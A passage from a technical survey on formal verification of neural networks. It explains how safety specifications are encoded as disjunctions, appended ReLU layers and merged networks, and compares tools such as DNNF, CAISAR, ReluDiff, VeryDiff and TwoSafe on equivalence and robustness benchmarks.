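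Input and output conditions can also come in pairs. Some networks in the NN4Sys benchmark predict where a database stores a record. Their specification is a list of input intervals, each with its own interval of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input that lies in one of the input intervals but produces an output outside the matching output interval. The verifier can check each pair separately.

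α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes together on a GPU during branch and bound, so a union of a few hundred is not a problem in itself. Some regions need far more, however. To cover everything in a large box except a smaller box inside it, the user needs up to two boxes per input, one on either side of the excluded range. That is 10 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 16,224 for the 8,112 inputs of the YOLO network.

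### Nested conditions

When a safe condition mixes "and" and "or", Li and colleagues rewrite it in conjunctive normal form, an "and" of "ors". The verifier then handles each "or" with the row test and proves them all separately. This is the mirror image of putting the query into disjunctive normal form. For example,

((F₁ > 0 **or** F₂ > 0) **and** F₃ > 0) **or** F₄ > 0

becomes

(F₁ > 0 **or** F₂ > 0 **or** F₄ > 0) **and** (F₃ > 0 **or** F₄ > 0).

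This formula barely grows, but others grow exponentially. Suppose a detector proposes n bounding boxes, and at least one of them must have both the right class and enough confidence. If we simplify each of these two requirements to a single inequality, the safe condition is an "or" of n pairs. A counterexample must violate at least one inequality in every pair, and there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which one. With 10 bounding boxes, the query has 1,024 disjuncts, each a conjunction of 10 rows. With the 845 bounding boxes of the YOLO network, the number of disjuncts would have 255 digits. Since Kotha and colleagues describe the counterexamples in that benchmark as a single conjunction, its specifications presumably use only one inequality per relevant detection.

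Even a short, ordinary requirement can expand into millions of disjuncts. Suppose the correct class must always be among the top five of 100. A counterexample is an input for which at least five of the other 99 classes score at least as high as the correct one. Written as an "or" over every possible group of five, the query has 71,523,144 disjuncts.

The verifier can apply the row test without listing every disjunct. On any input box, it can bound the 99 score differences once and count the rivals it can't prove score below the correct class. If there are at most four, no group of five can all reach the correct class's score, so the input box is safe. This gives the same answer as applying the row test to all 71.5 million disjuncts with the same bounds. For the detector, the verifier can check whether there is a bounding box for which both inequalities hold throughout the input box, which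 takes 2n bounds instead of 2ⁿ tests.

A verifier could therefore keep the nested formula and evaluate it on the row bounds. SMT solvers already work with nested formulas without expanding them. With multipliers, a verifier can't avoid the expansion this way, because each conjunction can need its own combination of rows. For the top-five property, that could mean tuning millions of sets of multipliers for a single box.

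## Compiling a specification into appended layers

Expanding a nested condition can produce far more conjunctions than a verifier could check. Users can avoid the expansion by appending layers to the network that evaluate the condition. These layers compute a single number from the outputs, and its sign shows whether the outputs are safe. The verifier bounds that number like any other output. Ehlers suggested this for Planet, and Bunel and colleagues used it to give all the verifiers in their comparison the same kind of problem.

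### From "and" and "or" to ReLUs

Any non-strict linear condition can take the form g ≥ 0, where g is a weighted sum of outputs plus a constant. The conditions g ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0 both hold exactly when the smaller of g and h is at least 0. At least one of them holds exactly when the larger is at least 0. An "and" therefore becomes a minimum and an "or" becomes a maximum, and each takes one ReLU:

min(g, h) = g − ReLU(g − h)

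max(g, h) = h + ReLU(g − h).

If g is larger than h, the ReLU outputs g − h, so the formulas give h and g. Otherwise it outputs 0, and they give g and h.

In the small classifier, class A has to beat classes B and C, so the extra output is

min(a − b, a − c) = (a − b) − ReLU(c − b).

Here c − b equals −2q, which is never positive, so class C never scores higher than class B. The ReLU therefore always outputs 0, and the extra output is a − b.

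Nested formulas work the same way, from the inside out. The condition

((F₁ > 0 **or** F₂ > 0) **and** F₃ > 0) **or** F₄ > 0

becomes max(min(max(F₁, F₂), F₃), F₄) > 0, which takes three ReLUs. In general, a formula made up of k conditions needs k − 1. For the detector with two requirements per bounding box, 845 boxes need 1,689 extra ReLUs, while the expanded query would have 2⁸⁴⁵ disjuncts.

A single ReLU gives both the minimum and the maximum of a pair, so appended layers can also sort. The correct class is among the top five of 100 if the fifth-smallest of its 99 score margins over the other classes is positive. Finding the smallest margin takes 98 comparisons, the next takes 97, and so on, so finding the fifth takes 480 ReLUs in total, compared with 71.5 million disjuncts in the expanded query.

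Bunel and colleagues point out that appending layers lets a single procedure handle properties with several "or" clauses, which Katz and colleagues had split into separate queries. They add that this doesn't make the problem any easier to solve.

### Carrying the inputs forward

A skip connection copies values from one point in a network to a later one. With skip connections, the appended layers can use inputs and hidden values as well as outputs, so a single condition can involve all three.

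The LinearizeNN benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, needs this. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera image, and includes a generator that produces the image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The benchmark's designers had approximated the controller with a set of linear models, each for its own region. They wanted to check that the network's output y stays within a fixed margin of the linear model m(x):

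m(x) + L ≤ y ≤ m(x) + U.

These limits depend on the input. Citing a limitation of VNN-LIB, the designers added a skip connection that carries the inputs forward alongside the output, and a linear layer that combines them. Neither addition contains a ReLU, so they don't make bound propagation less precise. The verifier bounds y − m(x) as one row, as it does for the car in a crosswind. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a user could write the same condition without changing the network.

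If a tool doesn't accept skip connections, the user can pass each input through the ordinary layers instead. If x is at least ℓ everywhere in the box, then ReLU(x − ℓ) + ℓ equals x, and the neuron is always active and needs no relaxation. But carrying the inputs this way makes every layer wider. The TLL Verify Bench benchmark gives an idea of how large such networks can get. Its networks compute a maximum of minimums of linear functions, as a compiled specification does. They naturally have several parallel paths, but many tools accept only fully connected networks, so the designer stacked the paths into one. The largest network has 67 million parameters, many of them zero, for a function of two inputs.

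### What the construction can express

These steps compile any Boolean combination of non-strict linear conditions on inputs, hidden values and outputs into one extra output. An input condition that doesn't describe a box becomes part of the formula, as the triangle constraint did. In principle, verifiers that use linear bounds can therefore still be asked to prove any quantifier-free linear property, as long as every input has finite limits. SMT solvers also accept unbounded inputs, but a ReLU relaxation needs a finite range.

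The outputs are safe exactly when the extra output is at least 0 if every condition in the formula is non-strict, or above 0 if every condition is strict. A mixture such as "g ≥ 0 and h > 0" doesn't fit either rule. The point g = 0, h = 1 is safe and the point g = 1, h = 0 is unsafe, but the extra output, min(g, h), is 0 at both. Other layers with a single output wouldn't help, because a ReLU network is continuous and the safe set here includes only part of its boundary. The user can still state the property exactly with two extra outputs per disjunct of the query, one for the non-strict conditions and one for the strict ones.

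The literature is imprecise on this point. Bunel and colleagues wrote the basic property with "≥" in 2017, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) changed it to ">". A positive minimum proves both versions, but if the minimum is exactly 0, only the "≥" version is true. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) requires the extra output to be non-negative whenever the condition holds. A proof needs the converse, that the condition holds whenever the extra output is non-negative. The formulas for min and max guarantee both.

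*DNNV* replaces "< d" with "≤ d′", where d′ is the largest representable number below d. According to the paper's appendix, such a number exists in floating point but not in the reals. A verifier that reasons about real numbers could therefore miss a violation between d′ and d. Replacing "< d" in the query with "≤ d" is safer because it slightly enlarges the unsafe set. A proof remains valid, although a reported counterexample may lie exactly on the boundary.

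### Slopes as multipliers

The extra ReLUs also need linear relaxations, which can make the bound tighter or looser than separate rows would, depending on whether the safe condition is an "or" or an "and".

Suppose the outputs are unsafe when y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, so the safe condition is an "or". The property holds if min(y₁, y₂) has a negative upper bound. In y₁ − ReLU(y₁ − y₂), the ReLU has a negative coefficient, so the verifier replaces it with the lower line α(y₁ − y₂):

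min(y₁, y₂) ≤ y₁ − α(y₁ − y₂) = (1 − α)y₁ + αy₂.

The slope α now acts as a multiplier between the two output rows. Setting it to 0 or 1 gives a single row, and values in between give weighted sums of both. A verifier that tunes its slopes therefore also tunes the multipliers, without any new code. With more than two rows, nested minimums can produce every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

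For example, the property whose two outputs were x and −x, with a threshold of 0.1, becomes y₁ = x − 0.1 and y₂ = −x − 0.1. The upper bound over the interval from −1 to 1 is |1 − 2α| − 0.1, where α is the slope. A slope of 0.5 gives a bound of −0.1, which proves the property. CROWN's fixed rule would choose a slope of 1, which gives a bound of 0.9 and doesn't prove it.

The construction has the same limits as explicit multipliers. In the earlier example with outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), no weighted sum was enough, and the best bound with the appended layers is 0.4. The input to the appended ReLU in this example is x, so splitting on it separates the two halves of the interval. But the bound stays at 0.4 in both halves unless the verifier also uses the split to tighten the ranges of the earlier neurons.

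When the safe condition is an "and" of several inequalities, the verifier needs a lower bound on their minimum, so it has to use the ReLU's upper line, which has no adjustable slope. If y₁ − y₂ ranges from ℓ to u, with ℓ < 0 < u, this line can overestimate the ReLU by up to u|ℓ|/(u + |ℓ|). For example, if y₁ = 1.2 + x₁ and y₂ = 1.2 + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, bounding each row separately gives a lower bound of 0.2 for both, which proves the property. The compiled version gives a lower bound of −0.8, which is too low to prove it. Splitting once on the appended neuron raises the bound to 0.2, but a classifier with 100 classes would have 98 such neurons.

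When a safety property requires several conditions to hold at once, it is better to keep the rows for those conditions separate, as α,β-CROWN does in practice. Zhou and colleagues, however, define the general verification problem with a matrix that computes score differences, followed by a layer that outputs the smallest one.

For a mixed formula such as the detector's, the verifier needs a lower bound on a maximum over bounding boxes, where each box contributes the minimum of two requirements. The bound on the maximum benefits from tunable weights, but the minimums are at a disadvantage because their bounds are fixed lines. The row test has the opposite strengths, because it bounds the two requirements separately but can't combine evidence from different boxes.

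### DNNV and DNNF

DNNV and its related tool DNNF append a different set of layers. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) introduced DNNF to make better use of adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to an input that alters a classifier's answer. Attacks are fast and work on large networks, but they can only look for violations of robustness, so DNNF turns other properties into robustness properties.

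Their example is DroNet, a network that receives a camera image from a drone and outputs a steering angle S and a probability of collision P. If P is at most 0.1, the angle must be within 5 degrees of zero. Like DNNV, DNNF handles each disjunct of the negated property separately, and here there is one for steering too far in each direction. For the disjunct with angles below −5 degrees, the appended layers compute

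ReLU(S + 5) + ReLU(P − 0.1).

Each term measures how far the output is from meeting one of the unsafe conditions, so the sum is 0 when all the conditions hold and positive otherwise. A second output is always 0. Together the two outputs form a two-class classifier, and an attack that makes it leave the first class has found a violation. According to the *Property Reduction* page of DNNV's documentation, the tool can also produce a reachability property, which requires the sum to be positive.

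In a bound-propagation verifier, the slopes act as multipliers here too: the lower line of each ReLU multiplies one unsafe condition by a number between 0 and 1. In the example with outputs x and −x, the sum is ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(0.1 + x). CROWN's fixed rule gives both ReLUs a slope of 1, so the lower bound is 0.2, which proves the property without tuning. The minimum needed tuned slopes for the same property, so layers that express the same condition can differ in whether they need tuning. The sum can only represent a conjunction, so DNNV and DNNF still create one network per disjunct and don't avoid the exponential expansion.

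DNNV's appended layers take only the network's outputs. DNNF also passes the inputs to its appended layers, and it adds a linear layer before the network to map a unit cube onto the smallest box containing the input region. The appended layers encode any input constraints the box doesn't capture. The algorithm accepts unions of polytopes, but the 2021 implementation accepted only unions of boxes.

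Shriver and colleagues report that the algorithm could express every property in 16 of 17 existing benchmarks. The exception was a cruise-control benchmark with properties about behaviour over time. The implementation fully covered 13 of the 17.

They then compared five attacks and a random-testing tool with several verifiers, allowing one hour per problem. On 100 problems about self-driving networks, the verifiers found 33 violations and the other tools found 82, including all 33. On ten DroNet properties, the verifiers found none because they didn't support the network's skip connections, while two of the attacks found violations of all ten. The median time to find a violation was 16 seconds.

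These results show that compiled properties are useful for finding counterexamples, but attacks can't prove that a property holds. People still use the tools to find counterexamples. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), for example, describes training a network on data from a physical system and then using DNNF to search that network for violations.

### CAISAR

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that edits networks automatically. Users write properties in the language of Why3, an established platform for verifying programs. CAISAR finds the calculations that VNN-LIB can't express, such as arithmetic on the inputs or feeding one network's output into another, and turns them into ONNX operators in a new network. It then sends the new network to verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, nnenum and Marabou.

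Unlike the min/max construction, which compiles Boolean structure, CAISAR mainly compiles arithmetic. Alberti and colleagues limit the translation to simple linear arithmetic because few verifiers support ONNX's "if" operator.

They tested it on the ten ACAS Xu properties. The original properties use physical units such as feet, but the networks expect rescaled inputs, so the usual benchmark files contain rescaled limits. CAISAR built the conversion into the network, which let the user state each property in its original units. The table compares the results on one network per property.

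| Tool | Rescaled properties | Original units, conversion in the network |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 proved, 4 timeouts | 2 proved, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 8 proved, 2 refuted | 6 proved, 1 refuted, 3 crashes |
| Marabou's Python interface | 6 proved, 2 refuted (1 wrongly), 2 timeouts | 4 refuted (all wrongly), 6 timeouts |

Marabou's command-line version couldn't run any of the edited networks because it didn't support the operator that joins values into one array.

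The conversion between units is linear, so it needs no relaxation and could merge into the neighbouring layers. The slowdown must therefore come from the way CAISAR writes the graph. Alberti and colleagues blame the many one-dimensional operations it inserts, since verifiers work best on large arrays. The times for nnenum support this explanation, since it needed at most three seconds longer than before where it didn't crash. DNNV already combines consecutive linear layers into one, and a similar step in CAISAR might remove much of the slowdown.

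A harder test used two networks in sequence. PyRAT and nnenum both timed out after an hour, while Marabou's Python interface reported the property as invalid. Alberti and colleagues regard it as an open question how much of a specification should go into the network.

### Networks as part of the specification

The appended part can also be a trained network, such as the stop-sign detector g in the example of Xie and colleagues, who call it a specification network. The network under test, f, chooses between turning left, turning right, accelerating and decelerating. If g detects a sign, f must decelerate. With both networks reading the same image, this condition compiles to

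max(g_no − g_yes, min(f_dec − f_left, f_dec − f_right, f_dec − f_acc)) ≥ 0.

The formula adds only three ReLUs, but the verifier also has to handle every ReLU in g.

A proof of this property is only as reliable as g. If g misses a stop sign, the condition holds for that image whatever f does. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. Specification networks can also be used to recognise realistic inputs, which would exclude counterexamples that could never occur in practice.

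A trained network can also be placed before the network under test to define its inputs. In a VNN-COMP benchmark on distribution shifts, a generative network takes an image and a short code and produces a sheared version of the image, which a digit classifier then classifies. The specification limits the code to a small region, which covers a realistic family of distortions that a box of pixel values would describe poorly.

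The cersyve benchmark goes furthest in this direction. It concerns safety certificates, networks that mark a set of a system's states as safe. For a certificate to be valid, every state in the set must obey the safety constraints, and the system must never leave the set once inside. The second requirement depends on how the controller acts and the system responds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the designers therefore combined the certificate, control policy, system dynamics and constraints into one ONNX model with two output conditions. The benchmark covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and the verifier must check the whole state space.

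Some of these tasks have nonlinear dynamics, but the models contain only linear layers, skip connections and ReLUs, so they presumably only approximate those dynamics. A proof about such a model applies to the real system only as far as the approximation is accurate.

### Is the verified file still the deployed one?

Roy and colleagues object to merging models before verification partly because the verifier then checks a different file from the one that runs in the deployed system. VNN-LIB keeps the query and the network in separate files to avoid this. The objection was made about merged copies of networks, but it applies equally to appended layers.

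A mistake in the added layers can make a proof worthless, and even a correct formula can fail in finite-precision arithmetic. For example, g − ReLU(g − h) equals the minimum of g and h. If g is 100,000,000 and h is −0.1, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds g − h to 100,000,000. The formula then returns 0 instead of −0.1, and an unsafe output passes the test that the minimum is at least 0. Scores are rarely that large, and a built-in minimum operator avoids the problem.

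Appending layers leaves the original network intact inside the larger file, so anyone can remove the additions and compare the rest with the deployed version. Since version 2.0, CAISAR (2024) has had an option to save the edited network for this kind of inspection. The comparison is harder if a tool also simplifies the network, as DNNV does when it merges normalisation layers into the layers before them.

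Shriver and colleagues also prove that their reduction preserves the truth of the property, but the proof covers only the algorithm, and a tool's code can still contain errors. DNNV checks each counterexample by running it on the network and confirming that it violates the property. Running this check on the original ACAS Xu networks would have exposed the false counterexamples from Marabou's Python interface. No similar test exists for a proof that a property holds, because there is no single input to run.

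The deployed system also includes more than the bare network. ACAS Xu needs its inputs rescaled before the network runs, and a mistake in that step could make the system unsafe even if every property of the network holds. Alberti and colleagues bring the verified file closer to the deployed system by adding the rescaling to it. In cersyve, the property concerns the controller and its surroundings together, so verifying the controller's file alone would not prove it.

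VNN-LIB 2.0 makes many of these edits unnecessary because users can state more in the query itself. The verifier may still append layers internally, but researchers can check that translation against the format's exact semantics. Users still have to supply a separate network for anything the query language can't define, such as a trained stop-sign detector.

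## Properties of several networks or several runs

Relational properties compare two runs of one network, or two networks that should behave alike. Users can usually put both copies in one file, much as a trained stop-sign detector can share a file with the network under test because both read the same image. But a verifier based on linear bounds then relaxes the two copies separately, so its bounds don't reflect how similar the copies are.

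### Four relational properties

A network f is monotone on a region X if raising its inputs never lowers its output:

for all x, x′ in X: if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Here x ≤ x′ means that no entry of x exceeds the matching entry of x′. If the output has to be monotone in only some inputs, the other inputs must be equal in x and x′.

Global robustness requires nearby inputs to have the same class:

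for all x, x′ in X: if |x − x′| ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

The limit ε applies to each entry separately. Ordinary, local robustness fixes x at one known input. The class of that input is a constant, so the property concerns only one run and fits VNN-LIB 1.0. Local monotonicity fits for the same reason. Kaulen and colleagues describe an example from Collins Aerospace, whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft components. The monotonicity properties in that example cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point.

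Equivalence compares a network f with a version g that engineers have quantised, pruned or retrained:

for all x in X: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε.

Teacher-student agreement concerns a network g that learned to imitate a larger network f. Their scores may have different scales, so it makes more sense to compare classes:

for all x in X: class(f(x)) = class(g(x)).

This is also called Top-1 equivalence. A weaker version requires agreement only where the teacher's confidence, meaning the softmax probability of its winning class, is at least a threshold τ.

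Cordeiro and colleagues class global robustness and global equivalence as "hyper-properties", which they define as guarantees for any input, not just inputs near the data. They put local equivalence in a different category. For a query format, however, the number of runs matters more than the size of the input region, and even local equivalence involves two networks.

In the worst case, proving that two networks are equivalent is no harder than verifying a single network. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove that Top-1 equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. So are ε-equivalence and proving an ordinary property of one network. The difficulties described below are therefore practical.

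### Merging two copies into one file

Because VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot refer to a second run, users build a larger network that contains both runs. To check whether two networks f and g are equivalent, they feed the same input x to both and add a final linear layer that computes f(x) − g(x). The verifier then checks whether any entry of this difference can be above ε or below −ε.

For monotonicity and global robustness, the two copies have identical weights but different inputs. The condition that links the inputs, such as |x − x′| ≤ ε, does not describe a box. A change of variables fixes this:

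x′ = x + δ.

The merged network takes x and δ as inputs. Global robustness restricts each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and monotonicity restricts it to non-negative values, so δ lies in a box in both cases. The second copy's first layer computes W(x + δ) + b, which is linear in x and δ, so using x + δ as that copy's input needs no relaxation.

For monotonicity, the upper limit on δ can be small. If no increase of up to 0.1 per input ever lowers the output, no larger increase does either, because it can be split into steps of at most 0.1 per input.

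One problem remains at the edges of the region. If x lies between 0 and 1 and δ between −0.1 and 0.1, x + δ can range from −0.1 to 1.1. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that this is sound but can produce false counterexamples, such as the pair 0 and −0.1. Shrinking the range of x to between 0.1 and 0.9 would be worse, because the proof would not cover some real pairs.

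Their solution uses three variables for each input. In this example they write

x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05u and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05v,

where s, u and v vary independently between −1 and 1. These formulas produce exactly the pairs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues designed them for their own verifier, but s, u and v form a box and the formulas are linear. The same substitution would therefore work in a merged file for any verifier that accepts boxes, at the price of one more variable per input.

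Splitting can also leave some pairs unchecked. If a verifier cuts the ranges of x and x′ at 0.5 and checks only pairs in the same half, it misses the pair 0.48 and 0.52. Splitting on x and δ, or on s, u and v, avoids this because every pair corresponds to a point in the box.

Merging also doubles the number of ReLUs, and comparing two runs on different inputs doubles the number of inputs too. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for one run but 10 billion for two. Checking equivalence doesn't double the inputs, because both networks receive the same input.

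### Why merged copies give loose bounds

The smallest example of a monotonicity check is a single ReLU. Suppose a verifier has to show that

ReLU(x + δ) − ReLU(x) ≥ 0

for x between −1 and 1 and δ between 0 and 0.1. This is true because a ReLU never decreases, and the exact minimum is 0.

Both ReLUs are uncertain, so the verifier relaxes each of them. For a lower bound on the difference, it needs the lower line α(x + δ) for the first ReLU and the upper line (x + 1)/2 for the second:

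ReLU(x + δ) − ReLU(x) ≥ (α − 0.5)x + αδ − 0.5.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the box is −|α − 0.5| − 0.5, so even the best slope, α = 0.5, gives a lower bound of only −0.5. The upper bound is also loose, at about 0.58 when the true maximum is 0.1. The two lines allow the first ReLU to be as low as possible while the second is as high as possible, although their inputs are almost the same.

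A relaxation of the difference itself doesn't have this problem. A ReLU never decreases and its slope never exceeds 1, so for δ ≥ 0

0 ≤ ReLU(x + δ) − ReLU(x) ≤ δ.

This gives the exact range, from 0 to 0.1, without any splitting.

Splitting at x = 0 also fixes the example. If x is at least 0, both ReLUs are active and the difference is δ. If x is at most 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first can't be negative. But the number of cases can grow exponentially in larger networks. For a network that adds up 100 ReLUs, each with its own input between −1 and 1, the separate relaxations give a lower bound of −50 on the change in the output. Each split on one of the inputs raises this bound by 0.5, so it stays negative until the verifier has split on all 100. The proof therefore needs 2¹⁰⁰ cases, while the relaxation of the difference needs one.

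Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested this weakness in *ReluDiff* by using verifiers to try to prove that a network equals itself. They merged two identical copies, fed both the same input and subtracted one output from the other. ReluVal, which splits the input region, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds without splitting, could not prove the property however long it ran.

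A small network from Athavale and colleagues shows why. It computes p + q, the score of class B in the small classifier, for inputs between 0 and 1. The neuron p is always active there, but q is uncertain, and the standard relaxation gives q an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. In two copies of the network, these errors are treated as independent, so the difference between the identical outputs appears to lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Athavale and colleagues give −1 to 1 because their calculation allows twice the error. A verifier that tracks the difference gets exactly 0.

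### Tracking the difference

ReluDiff pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and bounds their difference layer by layer. Let h_f and h_g be the values of a layer in the two networks, and Δ = h_g − h_f. After the next linear layer, the difference is

W_g Δ + (W_g − W_f) h_f + (b_g − b_f).

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, and the other two come from differences in this layer's weights and biases. If the networks are identical, only the first term remains. The difference after a ReLU always lies between 0 and the difference before it.

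When the sign of the difference Δ is unknown, the verifier has to approximate again, but the error depends on the size of the difference rather than the size of the values. If Δ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, linear bounds on the possible results are off by at most 0.05.

Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network with two inputs and two hidden layers, and a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Bounding the two outputs separately and subtracting puts the difference between −25.76 and 22.93. Merging the networks narrows this only slightly, to between −21.36 and 19.13. ReluDiff's first pass puts it between −0.53 and 6.81.

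ReluDiff splits the input region if the first pass doesn't prove the property. It proved 745 of 842 properties on networks for collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, while none of the other tools Paulsen and colleagues tested proved more than 413. ReluDiff only works on networks with the same structure, since otherwise there is no natural way to pair their neurons. NeuroDiff, a successor from the same year, used finer approximations of the difference.

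### Where difference tracking helps

VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues' tool, tracks differences with zonotopes. It distinguishes nine cases at each pair of ReLUs, depending on whether each is active, inactive or uncertain, and only three of these cases need a new error term. On the kind of property NeuroDiff checks, VeryDiff proved 169 instances on collision-avoidance networks, compared with NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 on digit classifiers, compared with 410.

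Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without difference tracking, which shows how much the tracking contributes. They ran α,β-CROWN on merged networks. The table gives the number of properties proved.

| Property | Networks | VeryDiff with tracking | VeryDiff without tracking | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | Pruned ACAS Xu | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| ε-equivalence | Pruned digit classifiers | 352 | 23 | 175 |
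| ε-equivalence | Pruned and retrained digit classifiers | 484 | 106 | not compared |
| Top-1 equivalence | Pruned digit classifiers | 885 | 895 | not compared |
| Top-1 equivalence | Pruned and retrained digit classifiers | 1,401 | 1,433 | not compared |
| Agreement where f is confident | Pruned and retrained particle classifiers | 77 | 73 | 18 |

Tracking helped enormously with ε-equivalence on digit classifiers, which have 784 inputs. It barely mattered on ACAS Xu, where splitting the five inputs works well without it. VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN in the first and last rows must therefore come mostly from something other than tracking. The hardware may explain part of the lead, since every tool ran on a single processor thread and α,β-CROWN normally uses a GPU.

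Researchers had disagreed about whether general verifiers and merged networks are good enough for checking equivalence. The results on the digit classifiers are good evidence that they aren't when the networks have many inputs and similar weights. But α,β-CROWN proved far more of these properties than VeryDiff did without tracking, so a strong general verifier can make up for some of the lost precision. It also found more counterexamples on the digit classifiers, 110 to VeryDiff's 62.

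Tracking the differences between f and g didn't help with Top-1 equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a limit of the whole approach. Suppose a verifier has proved that no score differs by more than 0.1 between f and g. The gap between two scores can then change by at most 0.2. But at some inputs f's top class may lead by only 0.01, so the bound doesn't rule out a different top class in g.

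A confidence threshold solves this by guaranteeing a larger lead. If f's confidence is at least τ, its winning score exceeds every other score by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.9 this lead is about 2.2, which a change of 0.2 can't overturn. The lead condition is linear in the scores, so a verifier can use it in place of the threshold without handling softmax. The two are equivalent for two classes, but for five classes and τ = 0.9 the lead condition allows outputs with a confidence as low as 0.69. Proofs are still valid, but some counterexamples may be false because their confidence is below τ.

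With this property, tracking mostly saved time. For one particle classifier with τ = 0.9, VeryDiff finished the proof in five minutes. Without tracking, it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes, despite making four times as many splits. However, most of the properties in this experiment were false, and VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries.

The benefit shrinks as the networks become less alike. In tests on rice classifiers, the median speedup was above 100 when the absolute weight differences added up to less than 20, and it fell as that sum grew. Tracking also helped less with four hidden layers than with two.

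The ReluDiff and NeuroDiff experiments included quantised networks, but Teuber and colleagues left them out because none of the available equivalence tools properly accounts for rounding errors. QEBVerif, a verifier designed for quantised networks, also tracks differences layer by layer. Because the quantised network's input determines the original network's input, QEBVerif only has to consider one input at a time.

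Other relational verifiers compare several runs of one network on known inputs. RABBit, for example, verifies networks against universal adversarial perturbations, where a single change δ makes the network misclassify every image in a set. With the images fixed, δ is the only unknown, and it ranges over a box. The network is safe if, for every δ in the box, it classifies at least one image correctly, so the condition to prove is an "or" over the images.

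### Global robustness and its cost

A classifier that assigns more than one class on a connected region cannot satisfy the simple formula for global robustness because, as Athavale and colleagues explain, inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Earlier work by some of the same researchers therefore required agreement only if the network's confidence at x was above τ. This version, which they call asymmetric, still doesn't allow a small change to turn a confident "dog" into a hesitant "cat". Their new, symmetric version requires agreement only when the network is confident about both inputs, which suits systems that send uncertain cases to a person.

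Their tool, TwoSafe, extends VeryDiff's method to different inputs to the same network. The table shows some of the results, with a limit of two hours per property.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | τ | Asymmetric version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved in 58 s |
| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved in 0.7 s | proved in 38 s |
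| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample in 11 s |

The symmetric version is weaker, so a proof of the asymmetric version also proves it, and a user could try whichever is faster. The counterexample in the last row also refutes the asymmetric version, which TwoSafe could not prove or refute directly.

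The difficulty of verification seems to depend more on depth than on the number of inputs or neurons. TwoSafe proved the activity-recognition properties without any splits, although that network has more than a hundred times as many inputs as ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu has six hidden layers and needed between 2,838 and 168,798 splits for the symmetric version. The activity-recognition network's training probably helped too, because it penalized large weights, which makes networks easier to verify.

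The ACAS Xu results are also not fully global, because they cover only a distant, slow intruder and a fast-moving aircraft, the same situation as in the property that limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1500. TwoSafe found no input in that region for which the network's confidence exceeds the threshold. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that if no such input exists, the guarantee holds trivially.

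The earlier tool for this kind of property merged two copies of the network and passed them to Marabou. Athavale and colleagues say it had handled at most 15 ReLUs, while Teuber and colleagues put the figure at 50. In the new experiments, it proved only the properties of a network with seven ReLUs. On the larger networks, it timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples caused by a rough approximation of softmax. TwoSafe added difference tracking but also changed the solver and the approximation, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from tracking.

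FairQuant, a verifier for fairness properties, divides the input space into parts and reports the proportion for which it can prove fairness. This result is weaker than a global proof but is still useful when some parts fail or take too long to check.

### Monotonicity and the missing switch in NN4Sys

The NN4Sys benchmark shows how these restrictions affect practical applications. The α,β-CROWN team and researchers at Northeastern University designed it around networks that replace parts of computer systems. Of the 12 networks that Kaulen and colleagues list, four estimate the size of database search results, six choose the quality of a video stream, and two are learned indexes, which locate records.

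The specifications for the first two groups include monotonicity, which needs the merged construction in VNN-LIB 1.0.

In the original design of the learned indexes, the networks form a tree. The first network's rough prediction determines which second-stage network gives the final answer. Verifiers did not support selecting a network this way, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the whole job.

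Unlike merging copies, this replacement changes the function. The larger network and the tree may give different answers for the same record, so a proof about the network does not establish anything about the tree. In this case, the limits of the tools changed what researchers verified as well as how they wrote it down.

A switch is a set of "if … then" conditions, so users could have kept the tree. They could merge each second-stage network with the first network and ask whether any input both selects that second-stage network and makes its answer wrong. Each query is a conjunction of conditions on the merged network's outputs, or a few such conjunctions. This takes at least one query for every second-stage network.

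### What a solver could gain from matching networks

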